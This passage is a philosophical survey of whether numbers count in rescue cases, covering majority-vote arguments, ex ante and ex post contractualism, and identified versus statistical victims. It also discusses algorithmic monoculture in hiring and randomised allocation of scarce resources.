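Majority rule also comes up in Taurek's footnote, and Henning's proposed equal vote is based on it. On this proposal, people whose lives are at stake have a claim to a say in the decision, much as a patient may refuse surgery that the surgeon thinks would help. If they disagree, each should have as much influence as impartiality allows.

Henning uses a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952 about choices between two options. Majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions:

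- It gives a single verdict for every set of votes, even if the verdict is a tie.
- It doesn't matter who cast which vote.
- It doesn't favour either option.
- If the vote is tied, one person changing their mind in favour of an option makes that option win.

The rescuer has a duty to follow the vote, whatever the result. If two of three castaways vote for a coin toss, the rescuer should toss a coin, even if the rescuer thinks this is a mistake. As far as this argument goes, a rescuer who ignores the vote wrongs the castaways just as much by saving the larger group as by saving the smaller one.

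Where voting is impossible, Henning thinks the rescuer should estimate how people would vote. If a friend's house is on fire and firefighters can save either a diary or a stamp collection, we should choose the stamps if we know the friend would, even if we think the friend would be better off with the diary. This differs from asking what people would choose if they didn't know which group they were in, because the southerners vote knowing that they are southerners.

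Werner's published reply, *Rescue Cases, the Majority Rule, and the Greatest Number* (2024), shows that the largest group can lose even if everyone votes selfishly. Three boats are sinking, one with three people aboard and the others with two each. The rescuer can go to the three, or steer into fog and reach one of the smaller boats at random. The four people on the smaller boats each have an even chance of rescue if the rescuer steers into the fog and no chance otherwise. They outvote the three, and the rescuer saves two people.

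One response is to give the four votes less weight because they would secure only a 50% chance of survival. Werner doubts this, since the four have as much to lose as the three. The problem also arises without the fog, if the rescuer can reach any of the boats but their passengers can't communicate. People on a smaller boat can't expect a majority for saving their own boat, so their best hope is to vote for a lottery between the two smaller boats and trust that the people on the other one will reason the same way.

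The gap between votes and numbers can be much larger. If one boat has 50 people aboard and 26 others have two each, the 52 people on the small boats can outvote the 50, and the rescuer will save two people instead of 50. Henning can accept this, since numbers matter in the argument only as votes. But the argument is then a weaker defence of saving the greater number than it first appeared.

Each southerner has an equal vote in every emergency but is on the winning side only 30% of the time. Henning holds that people who outvote others don't have more influence, because each person's influence consists in casting one vote. This view is easier to accept for a single vote than for a long series in which the same people keep losing.

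The southerners would do better if the captain drew one vote at random and followed it, a method called lottery voting that Ben Saunders has proposed for rescues. The group of two would win 40% of the time, giving southerners a 46% chance of rescue and northerners 56%. Henning objects that if chances matter enough to justify this method, people should be able to vote on the chances themselves, and they could then manipulate the result. Suppose eight of nine people vote to give one group a 90% chance, and the ninth wants 80%. The ninth person can bring the group's chance down to 80% by voting for 0%.

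Voting once on a standing rule could be even worse for the southerners. A northern majority might adopt a rule of always sailing north, even when more people are in danger in the south. Henning's argument doesn't require voters to be impartial, and it allows rules that save fewer people if those affected had a democratic role in making them. For example, some organ waiting lists admit patients who need several organs, even though those organs could have saved several other people.

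### Whether equality takes a side

Taurek and Parfit both appeal to equality, but Parfit thinks that giving each person equal weight is why we should save more people. Muñoz argues that equality supports neither of them.

Muñoz borrows two ideas from voting theory. One is anonymity. A rule is *anonymous* if swapping two people's preferences never changes the result. Majority rule passes this test. If Bob and Cait outvote Al, and Al and Bob then swap preferences, Al and Cait outvote Bob with the same result. Rescuing people with high IQs first would fail, because the result depends on who is in which position. Muñoz thinks Taurek merely asserts that counting is like the IQ rule.

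Taurek's view passes the test too. Muñoz compares it to a unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if everybody prefers it. Everyone has the same veto, so nobody counts for more than anyone else. Similarly, Taurek thinks no group is large enough to create a duty to abandon even one person on the other side.

Unanimity lacks *responsiveness*, which requires that one person's change of mind break a tie. Kamm and Scanlon have argued that we don't give someone equal consideration if their presence makes no difference to a tie. Muñoz replies that a rule requiring a two-thirds majority isn't responsive either, yet seems to treat voters equally. Unanimity also lets each person turn a defeat into a tie, and it isn't obvious why the power to break ties should matter more to equality than the power to make them. Muñoz conjectures that no argument from neutral premises can settle whether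 numbers count.

This is a good answer to the comparison with IQ, at least for a single emergency. But Muñoz sets permanent majorities aside because one-off rescues don't have them. Arash Abizadeh argues that members of a persistent majority have more power than other voters, since the results match their wishes more often. Muñoz finds this intriguing but thinks it relies on a controversial measure of power.

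Anonymity does little to help the southerners. If a southerner and a northerner changed places, each would get the other's chance of rescue, but they won't. Although the counting policy treats people alike in each emergency, it leaves them with unequal prospects over the years. Someone who thinks equal concern is about prospects can accept Muñoz's argument and still agree with Taurek about the south.

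### When one algorithm rejects the same people everywhere

Software can create a standing minority unrelated to where people live. If many employers screen applicants with the same program, the people it scores badly may be rejected wherever they apply. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman warned in 2022 about such "algorithmic leviathans". Someone rejected by one employer for a silly reason loses one job, but a program that every employer uses can shut them out of a whole line of work. Creel and Hellman recommend choosing at random among models that perform about equally well, so that one model's mistakes don't lead every employer to reject the same person.

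*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the same people are rejected everywhere they apply, using about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used models from the vendor pymetrics, which score applicants on how they play online games. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, however, the rate of total rejection was very close to what independent decisions would produce.

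Bommasani and colleagues also ran every applicant through every model. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. But applicants would have to apply for 25 positions each to bring the share rejected for every position below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Whether the same people are rejected everywhere depends largely on how similar the programs are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates firms that screen résumés with language models. Slightly more applicants are rejected by every firm when the firms all choose models from one company, or all choose the latest models, than when they choose at random. The effect is much larger when every firm uses the same model.

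Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, extend the case for randomising to scarce resources in general, including life-saving medicine. They adopt Broome's view that people can have a claim to a good, and that a lottery gives some satisfaction to the claims of those who lose. Stronger claims should bring better chances, but weaker claims should still bring some chance. They add that a program can only estimate how strong people's claims are, and that always choosing the people with the highest scores repeatedly imposes the program's errors on the same people.

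One proposal would sometimes randomise only part of the allocation. In one version, half the places go to the highest scorers, and a weighted lottery among the people nearest the cutoff decides the rest. In a simulation with places for a quarter of the applicants, this reduced the expected usefulness of the choices by about 2%. With more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by over 20%.

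In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared algorithm leaves more people without jobs. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out however the firms choose. A candidate whom one firm ranks second may be the best one left for the next firm, because the top candidate has already taken a job. If three candidates apply to two firms with one job each, and every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

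This is compatible with what Bommasani and colleagues found, since they measured recommendations rather than jobs, and more people can pass screening without more people being hired. But it does weaken a contractualist argument that Hedden and Raghavan attribute to Creel. On that argument, people excluded everywhere could reasonably reject the system if an alternative with little added burden would reduce such exclusion without merely moving it to others, but if only the job matters, randomising does move it to others.

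### From jobs to rescues

A lottery for a fixed number of jobs affects only who gets them, while a coin toss between groups of different sizes also affects how many people live. The case for randomising is therefore strongest in rescues where the groups are the same size, and in those cases the counting policy already requires a coin toss. A dispatch program that always broke ties in favour of the first site on its list could abandon the same villages each time without saving any more people.

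Jain and colleagues' method gives no special weight to the larger group. All five people in an island emergency have equally strong claims, so the method would begin by drawing one of them at random. If the ship then saved everyone in that person's group, the result would be the same as with lottery voting, and would save 0.4 fewer lives per emergency on average than always saving the larger group.

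Patients with different prospects raise another difficulty. Jain and colleagues compare two patients who need the same kidney and have survival chances of 51% and 49% with two others whose chances are 99% and 1%. A lottery weighted by these chances seems fair for the first pair. For the second, they accept the philosopher Brad Hooker's objection that it would be very unfair if the patient with the 1% chance won. Yet both lotteries lose the same number of lives on average, about one for every hundred kidneys, compared with always choosing the patient with the better chance. The objection must therefore be about the strength of the claims, which is why Jain and colleagues suggest leaving very strong and very weak claims out of the draw.

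A pluralist might hold lotteries only between groups of similar size, but a numbers sceptic can't use the same reasoning to justify that limit, because nobody in a group of five has a stronger claim than the person who is alone.

Job seekers can also try again. An applicant who enters ten separate lotteries has ten chances, whereas someone left on the island may have only one. Transplant patients are more like job seekers, because several hospitals may assess the same patient. But if those hospitals all use one model, its mistake about a patient could lead every hospital to reject them.

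The argument from uncertainty carries over best. Suppose a dispatch program estimates group sizes from mobile phone signals and misses 30% of people in the south because fewer of them carry phones. With six people in danger there and five in the north, it estimates about four in the south and sends the ship north. It will make the same mistake every time, saving five people when it could have saved six. A coin toss would save 5.5 on average, so here the lottery protects the southerners and saves more lives than the program does. An accurate count would save six, but it would not help southerners in the emergencies where they really are outnumbered.

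## What else follows if policies are justified by each person's prospects

The islanders supported the counting policy because it gave each of them the best chance of surviving. Other policies also improve everyone's prospects, and anyone who thinks this reason justifies the policy for rescues has to ask whether it justifies those policies too. Some of them seem clearly right, but others would let someone die to spare many people a headache.

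### A vaccine that will kill about a hundred children

Francis discusses a case in which a government can vaccinate 100 million children against a serious but nonfatal disease. The vaccine gives each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, so it will kill about 100 children, and the chance that it kills none is less than 1 in 10^43. If the disease is bad enough, vaccination is still in every child's interest, and it seems the government should go ahead.

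An aggregationist can justify the vaccine by weighing about 100 deaths against millions of cases of the disease. *Ex ante contractualism*, which measures complaints by people's prospects, justifies it by considering each child separately, because no child can complain about a vaccine that improves their prospects.

In 1998, Scanlon and Reibetanz both defended *ex post contractualism*, which measures complaints by outcomes. Suikkanen (2019) notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon has since endorsed the ex ante view. The ex post view seems to rule out the vaccine, because a child who dies from it has a stronger complaint than any child who would otherwise have had the disease.

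*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice between the two views as a dilemma. Contractualists who consider actual outcomes find it hard to justify the risks that most public policies create. If they consider only expected outcomes, it isn't clear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everyone's gains and losses.

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a starker example. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, assigns full health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, which makes the first vaccine worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. Frick would choose the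 second, though about 1,000 children would die. The ex post view favours the first.

Frick asks what we would choose for one child. If Clara were the only patient, the second vaccine would clearly be better for her, and she would have no complaint if she turned out to be unlucky. Frick sees no reason why an unlucky child should have a complaint just because 999,999 others took the same gamble. (Barnett made a similar move from one person to six when arguing that a rescuer should save the five.)

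Francis has a related objection to the ex post view. Suppose 99 million people have to enter a lottery with 100 million tickets, and anyone whose number comes up will die. You can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. The ex post view treats the 99% chance that somebody will die as if one person faced it. But if Bill were the only entrant, with one ticket, it would be fine to prevent the broken fingers, just as it is fine to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the tiny risk to pedestrians. Bill's risk stays the same when the others join, so an anti-aggregationist can hardly claim that his complaint gets stronger.

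Defenders of the ex post view can reply that what actually happens to a child matters more than what seemed likely before the injection, or that people who expect to benefit from a risk would withdraw their complaints about it.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also can't explain why victims of risky but beneficial practices should receive compensation. If the vaccine was in a child's interest beforehand, and that is enough to justify the policy, it is unclear what the government would be compensating the parents for if the child died. A hospital with a counting policy would face the same question from Maria's family.

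### A rule that seems fine until someone has to carry it out

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because some rules are in everyone's interest when adopted but seem monstrous when applied. For example, a society might pick a few people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Each person would probably benefit from the discoveries and would have only a tiny chance of being picked.

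Frick's answer, which Suikkanen describes, is a "decomposition test". If a policy involves several voluntary actions, each must be justifiable to everyone when somebody performs it. The experiments fail because the researchers can't justify strapping down an unwilling subject. The vaccine passes because nobody has to do anything to the unlucky children after the injection.

The hospital's counting policy has two stages: its adoption in January and the doctor's choice in June to save the five patients over Maria. If only individual losses matter, Maria's complaint is only as strong as each of theirs, so the doctor's action passes Frick's test. But if rescuers owe everyone an equal chance once they know who is where, the doctor wrongs Maria, and the policy fails the test even though it was in her interest in January. Under this test, the argument from advance prospects therefore works for a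 sceptic who thinks a rescuer may save either group, but not for one who thinks the lottery is obligatory.

A hospital could try to avoid the second stage by having a program dispense the drug, so that nobody acts after January. *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (Dougherty 2013) cites two examples from James Lenman that suggest this wouldn't help. In one, the government holds a lottery, gives the winners a benefit and sends the police to kill the losers. In the other, someone presses a button, and a machine runs the lottery and kills the losers. The second scheme involves only one human action, but it is hardly more acceptable than the first. If so, the test has to cover what the machine will do as well as what people do.

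### One man or eight hundred

The ex ante view has its most awkward results when some people's fates are already known. In one of Francis's cases, a Californian called Ted will die unless you help him. You could instead help eight million New Yorkers, 800 of whom will otherwise be chosen at random to die. Ted is an *identified* victim because we know he is the one who will die, while the 800 are *statistical* victims because nobody yet knows who they will be.

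Each New Yorker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, while Ted's death is certain. If we compare individual prospects in pairs, Ted has by far the strongest complaint, so you should save him and let 800 people die. Francis thinks this is plainly wrong, and describes a more extreme choice between saving Ted's left hand and saving a trillion people who will be picked at random from a quintillion. Each of the quintillion has only a one-in-a-million chance of death, so the same reasoning may favour saving the hand.

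Before anyone knows who will be Ted, everyone has the same prospects. A person equally likely to be any of the 8,000,001 people has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying if the policy is to save the identified victim, and a 1 in 8 million chance if the policy is to save the 800, so everyone would choose the policy of saving the 800.

The same reversal occurs in two smaller cases. In one, which Suikkanen recounts from Reibetanz, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them will certainly hit it. Only you can operate the mine detector, but you are weak and will get pneumonia if you go out. The mine would do ten times as much harm as the pneumonia. Each labourer has a 1% chance of that harm, which makes their expected harm a tenth of yours, so on the ex ante view you may stay in bed. Reibetanz objects that one labourer is sure to suffer the full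 injury, and that it is morally irrelevant that we don't know which one.

In Frick's case, a miner called Jones is trapped. The money for his rescue could instead make the mine safer for 100 future workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. That would save two lives on average, but Frick's comparison of individual complaints favours rescuing Jones.

| Case | Largest individual stake now | Prospects if each person could be anyone |
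|---|---|---|
| Unexploded mine (pneumonia = 1) | Operator loses 1; each labourer expects to lose 0.1 | Using the detector costs 0.01; staying in bed costs 0.1 |
| Trapped miner | Jones faces certain death; each worker's risk changes by 2 percentage points | Rescue leaves a 3% risk of death; a safer mine leaves 2% |
| Ted | Ted faces certain death; each New Yorker has a 1 in 10,000 risk | Saving Ted leaves a 1 in 10,000 risk; saving the 800 leaves 1 in 8 million |

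In each row, current prospects favour the one person, and earlier prospects favour the larger number. Doctors face a similar conflict in preventive medicine, where treating everyone a little may save more people than concentrating on those most at risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism captures our intuitions in many of these cases but might be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

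### Which moment counts?

If a policy's justification depends on people's prospects, we need to specify when to measure them. An obvious answer is when the decision-maker settles what will happen. On that answer, a mining company that writes its rule before any accident should spend the money on safety, while a company that waits until Jones is trapped should spend it on rescuing him. This holds even if the workers, the money and the number of expected deaths are the same at both companies.

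There is some case for this, though it looks arbitrary. At the first company, each worker, including the one who ends up trapped, has had a lower risk of death since the rule came into force. At the second, nobody has had that benefit, and Jones can fairly ask why he should die for the sake of a rule that the company could have adopted but didn't. But the second company may then have to let two people die on average to save one, or 20 people if there are 1,000 future workers.

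Frick agrees that this goes too far, and he takes a pluralist view. Complaints from individuals give us one kind of moral reason, which he calls "reasons of equity", and these usually favour the identified person. But we also have reasons to make people's lives go better, and these can outweigh reasons of equity when enough statistical lives are at stake. Frick would therefore save Jones if that meant losing only a few expected lives, but not if it meant losing too many.

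Francis objects, following a point of Seth Lazar's, that if we simply add up these reasons of well-being, enough headaches will outweigh a death. If we find some way of preventing that while still saving the 800, we will have a complete account of when losses add up under risk, and we will no longer need the reasons of equity. Rüger adds that a defender of the ex post view could avoid that view's bad results in the same way. These objections may not defeat a pluralist who thinks both kinds of reason are real. But a numbers sceptic can't adopt Frick's answer, because it justifies saving the 800 by adding up benefits to different people.

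Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, defends a version of the ex ante view on which it matters whether anyone is already doomed when we act. Suppose we can stop a deadly epidemic only by letting Bob Johnson, in Florida, lose a leg, or by releasing a dust cloud over the 40 million people of California. The dust will kill exactly one Californian, who has a rare genetic trait. Nobody knows who has it, but that person is certain to die if we release the dust. Steuwer thinks their complaint is as strong as if we knew their name, so we should let Bob lose his leg.

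Suppose a giant roulette wheel replaces the dust and will kill one random Californian. If the spin is truly undetermined, nobody is bound to die before it happens. Each Californian has a 1 in 40 million chance of death, so Steuwer would let us spin the wheel and spare Bob's leg, because contractualists must justify their actions to separate people. A president who apologized to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" would be speaking to one person, but an apology to whoever the wheel will hit has no particular recipient until the wheel stops.

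On this view, as on Almeida's view of Batman's choice, a lot depends on physics. On Steuwer's view, a vaccine that kills only children with an undetected genetic trait seems as objectionable as one that kills a child we could name, while a vaccine that kills by pure chance is acceptable. Parents who know only that the risk is one in a million would have no reason to care about the difference. The hospital's counting policy would also be justified only if each patient's future illness was undetermined in January. If Maria was always going to be the one who needed the whole supply, she was already doomed under the policy when the hospital adopted it.

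Steuwer also argues that ex post contractualists can't claim to treat statistical lives fairly. Suppose that instead of the wheel there is a gas with a 1 in 40 million chance of killing everyone in California. The expected number of deaths is one, as with the wheel, but the chance that anyone will die is only 1 in 40 million. An ex post view that discounts complaints by that probability implies that we should save Bob's leg, as the ex ante view does. Ex post contractualists can avoid this result only by adding up small complaints.

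In Ted's case it is undetermined which 800 people would die, and Francis reports that Steuwer seems to find saving Ted defensible. Steuwer thinks that describing the alternative as letting 800 people die begs the question, since one could also describe it as leaving eight million people with a small risk. Francis replies that both descriptions are true, and that 800 people still die under the second. That seems right, although a strict numbers sceptic would still ask why 800 deaths should count for more than one death.

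Francis's own solution separates the ways a claim can be strong. A New Yorker's 1 in 10,000 risk of death is a risk of something terrible, so it is serious enough to count against Ted's certain death. But the risk is small, so it isn't strong enough to stop us from counting other people's minor harms. We can add up all the claims that count, weighting each by its expected loss. The 800 outweigh Ted, and the government can vaccinate the children.

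Francis's view also has an implication that is hard to accept. If a random Californian will die unless we let everyone in Texas have a migraine, it implies that we should prevent the migraines, provided there are enough Texans. Francis makes this easier to accept with the example of in-flight entertainment. The pollution from making these systems may kill between 100 and 330 people a year, judging by the industry's share of the world economy, yet few of us think the manufacturers must stop. We might think they must if the victims were a few known people with a rare allergy.

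### A billion headaches and one death

Dougherty shows how hard it is to hold that no number of small benefits can outweigh a death while also accepting everyday risks. Most people think you should save one person's life rather than cure a billion headaches. Most also think you may expose someone to a tiny risk of death for a small benefit to that same person, as when we drive friends to the airport to spare them the subway or serve them raw fish because they enjoy it.

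Suppose someone has swallowed a poison that will give them a headache and then kill them. You can bring only one of two antidotes. The reliable one will certainly save their life but won't help the headache. The chancy one has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing, but otherwise it will save their life and cure the headache. If that risk is small enough, you may bring the chancy antidote.

If you may give one person the chancy antidote, which cures a headache but leaves a one-in-a-billion chance of death, it seems you may give it to the next person, and so to any number of people. If eight billion people took it, about eight would die, and the chance that everyone survived would be only about 1 in 3,000. With enough people, it becomes as close to certain as you like that about one in every billion will die while the rest lose their headaches. Dougherty adds that if it is wrong to bring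 about a particular pattern of benefits and deaths, it is also wrong to make that pattern nearly certain. It follows that you may cure 999,999,999 headaches instead of saving a life, which most people deny.

Unlike the people in Parfit's community, nobody here takes the risk more than once, so nobody accumulates a large burden. The most natural objection is to the step from one person to many. Parfit wrote that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when people will take it a very large number of times. Dougherty thinks this is a mistake when the risks are independent. If you wonder on Tuesday whether you left the gas on, whether you should go back depends on whether Tuesday's risk justifies the trouble, not on how often you took the same risk last year. If all the risks together aren't worth all the convenience, no single one was worth it either.

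The ex ante view offers a solution. It lets you give everyone the chancy antidote, because this is in each person's interest, but it forbids you to abandon an identified person to cure other people's headaches. Dougherty rejects this solution because of another case. A billion people have taken the poison, and a machine will distribute vials to them at random. You can fill it with a billion vials that save lives but leave the headaches, or with 999,999,999 vials that save lives and cure the headaches. The second option is in everyone's interest if avoiding a headache is worth a one-in-a-billion risk of death, but Dougherty finds it clearly wrong to leave one person without a vial.

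Each person's prospects here are the same as with the chancy antidote. The main difference is that the machine is certain to leave exactly one person dead, while a billion doses of the chancy antidote would kill nobody about 37% of the time and more than one person about 26% of the time. Anyone who accepts the antidotes but not the missing vial has to explain why that difference matters so much. Dougherty offers no solution. We could give up lifts to the airport, or we could give up the judgement about the billion headaches, perhaps because we can't really imagine a billion people.

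### Does the ex ante view aggregate after all?

Rüger thinks results like these show that the ex ante view implicitly adds up losses. In one case, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose where he will shoot. Zeta is behind ordinary glass and will die if he fires at her box. The other 25 are behind heavy glass. If he fires at them, flying debris will disfigure them permanently but not severely, reducing each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. A contractualist should tell him to fire at the 25.

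Then the villain makes the boxes opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is behind the ordinary glass. Each hostage now has an expected well-being of 9.52 if the villain fires at the 25 boxes, and 9.62 if he fires at the last one. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let him kill whoever is in the last box. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make it right to sacrifice a person to protect others from a much smaller harm.

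The answer depends on the number of hostages. With 19 people behind the heavy glass, everyone's prospects would be better if the villain fired at those 19, but with 21 or more, everyone's prospects would be better if he fired at the last box. Yet nobody's injury gets worse as the number increases. Rüger concludes that the ex ante view overlooks the separateness of persons, which is supposed to be the reason for rejecting aggregation.

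Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating". Like the airline traveller, each hostage uses the numbers only to estimate their own risk, so the objection that the hostages are aggregating doesn't quite succeed.

The example is still a serious problem, because the same reasoning that implies the captain should go north also implies the villain should shoot the person in the last box.

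### Accepting the policy for deaths alone

A sceptic who supports the counting policy might try to avoid the conclusion that curing enough headaches can justify a death. In the drug shortage, whoever loses out dies, whichever policy the hospital adopts. In the cases of the missing vial and the glass boxes, one person dies so that others can avoid a much smaller harm. The sceptic could therefore require that a policy improve everyone's prospects and leave nobody with a loss far greater than any loss it spares someone else. The second condition compares one person's loss with another's, without adding losses together. The counting policy meets it, but a policy under which one person dies so that 999,999,999 headaches are cured doesn't.

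Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, suggests that a loss is too small to compete with someone's death if the person facing it would have a duty to bear it to save that life. People must put up with a headache to save a stranger, but they needn't give up a leg. By this test, Frick's second vaccine is acceptable, because it spares each child a paralysed leg. The answer in the glass boxes case depends on how bad the disfigurement is.

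Lazar's own theory allows more aggregation than a numbers sceptic can accept. Under it, no number of headaches can outweigh one person's 90% risk of death, but enough headaches can outweigh a 1 in 10,000 risk. When the harms on both sides are deaths, the theory compares the expected totals. If Xavier has an even chance of dying and ten million others each have a one-in-a-million chance, we should help the ten million, because their risks add up to ten expected deaths and his is only half of one. Lazar accepts that if one unknown person out of a billion will die, enough headaches can outweigh that death too.

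Suikkanen's compromise is more useful to the sceptic. It judges complaints ex post, but lets people complain about the risks they had to live with as well as the harm they suffered. If someone plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still complain about the risk. In the drug shortage, a person who dies under the lottery policy can complain of death and of an earlier 1/2 risk of it, while a person who dies under the counting policy can complain of death and of an earlier 1/6 risk. The deaths are equally bad, so the greater risk counts decisively against the lottery. We don't have to decide how much risk is as bad as a death, as we do for the vaccines, where the harms are different.

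Neither approach makes everyday risks easy to justify. If a policy mustn't sacrifice anyone's life for other people's convenience, a city can't let people drive to the shops for popcorn, since some of those trips will eventually kill someone. The sceptic could exempt a single trip because it will almost certainly harm nobody, but would then need an answer to Dougherty's argument that a risk is no worse for being one of many. So the sceptic can count deaths at the level of policy without having to let someone die to spare others headaches, but only by adding a principle that forbids some risks that nearly everyone takes.

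The extra condition doesn't help with Ted, because there are deaths on both sides. A government that sets its policy before anyone knows who will be in danger can justify to each person, including Ted, a policy of saving the 800. A rescuer with no such policy can't give Ted that justification. If the sceptic compares people's current prospects, this rescuer must save Ted. If the sceptic compares only what each person stands to lose, the rescuer may save either Ted or the 800, just as Taurek thinks the owner of the drug may save either David or the five.
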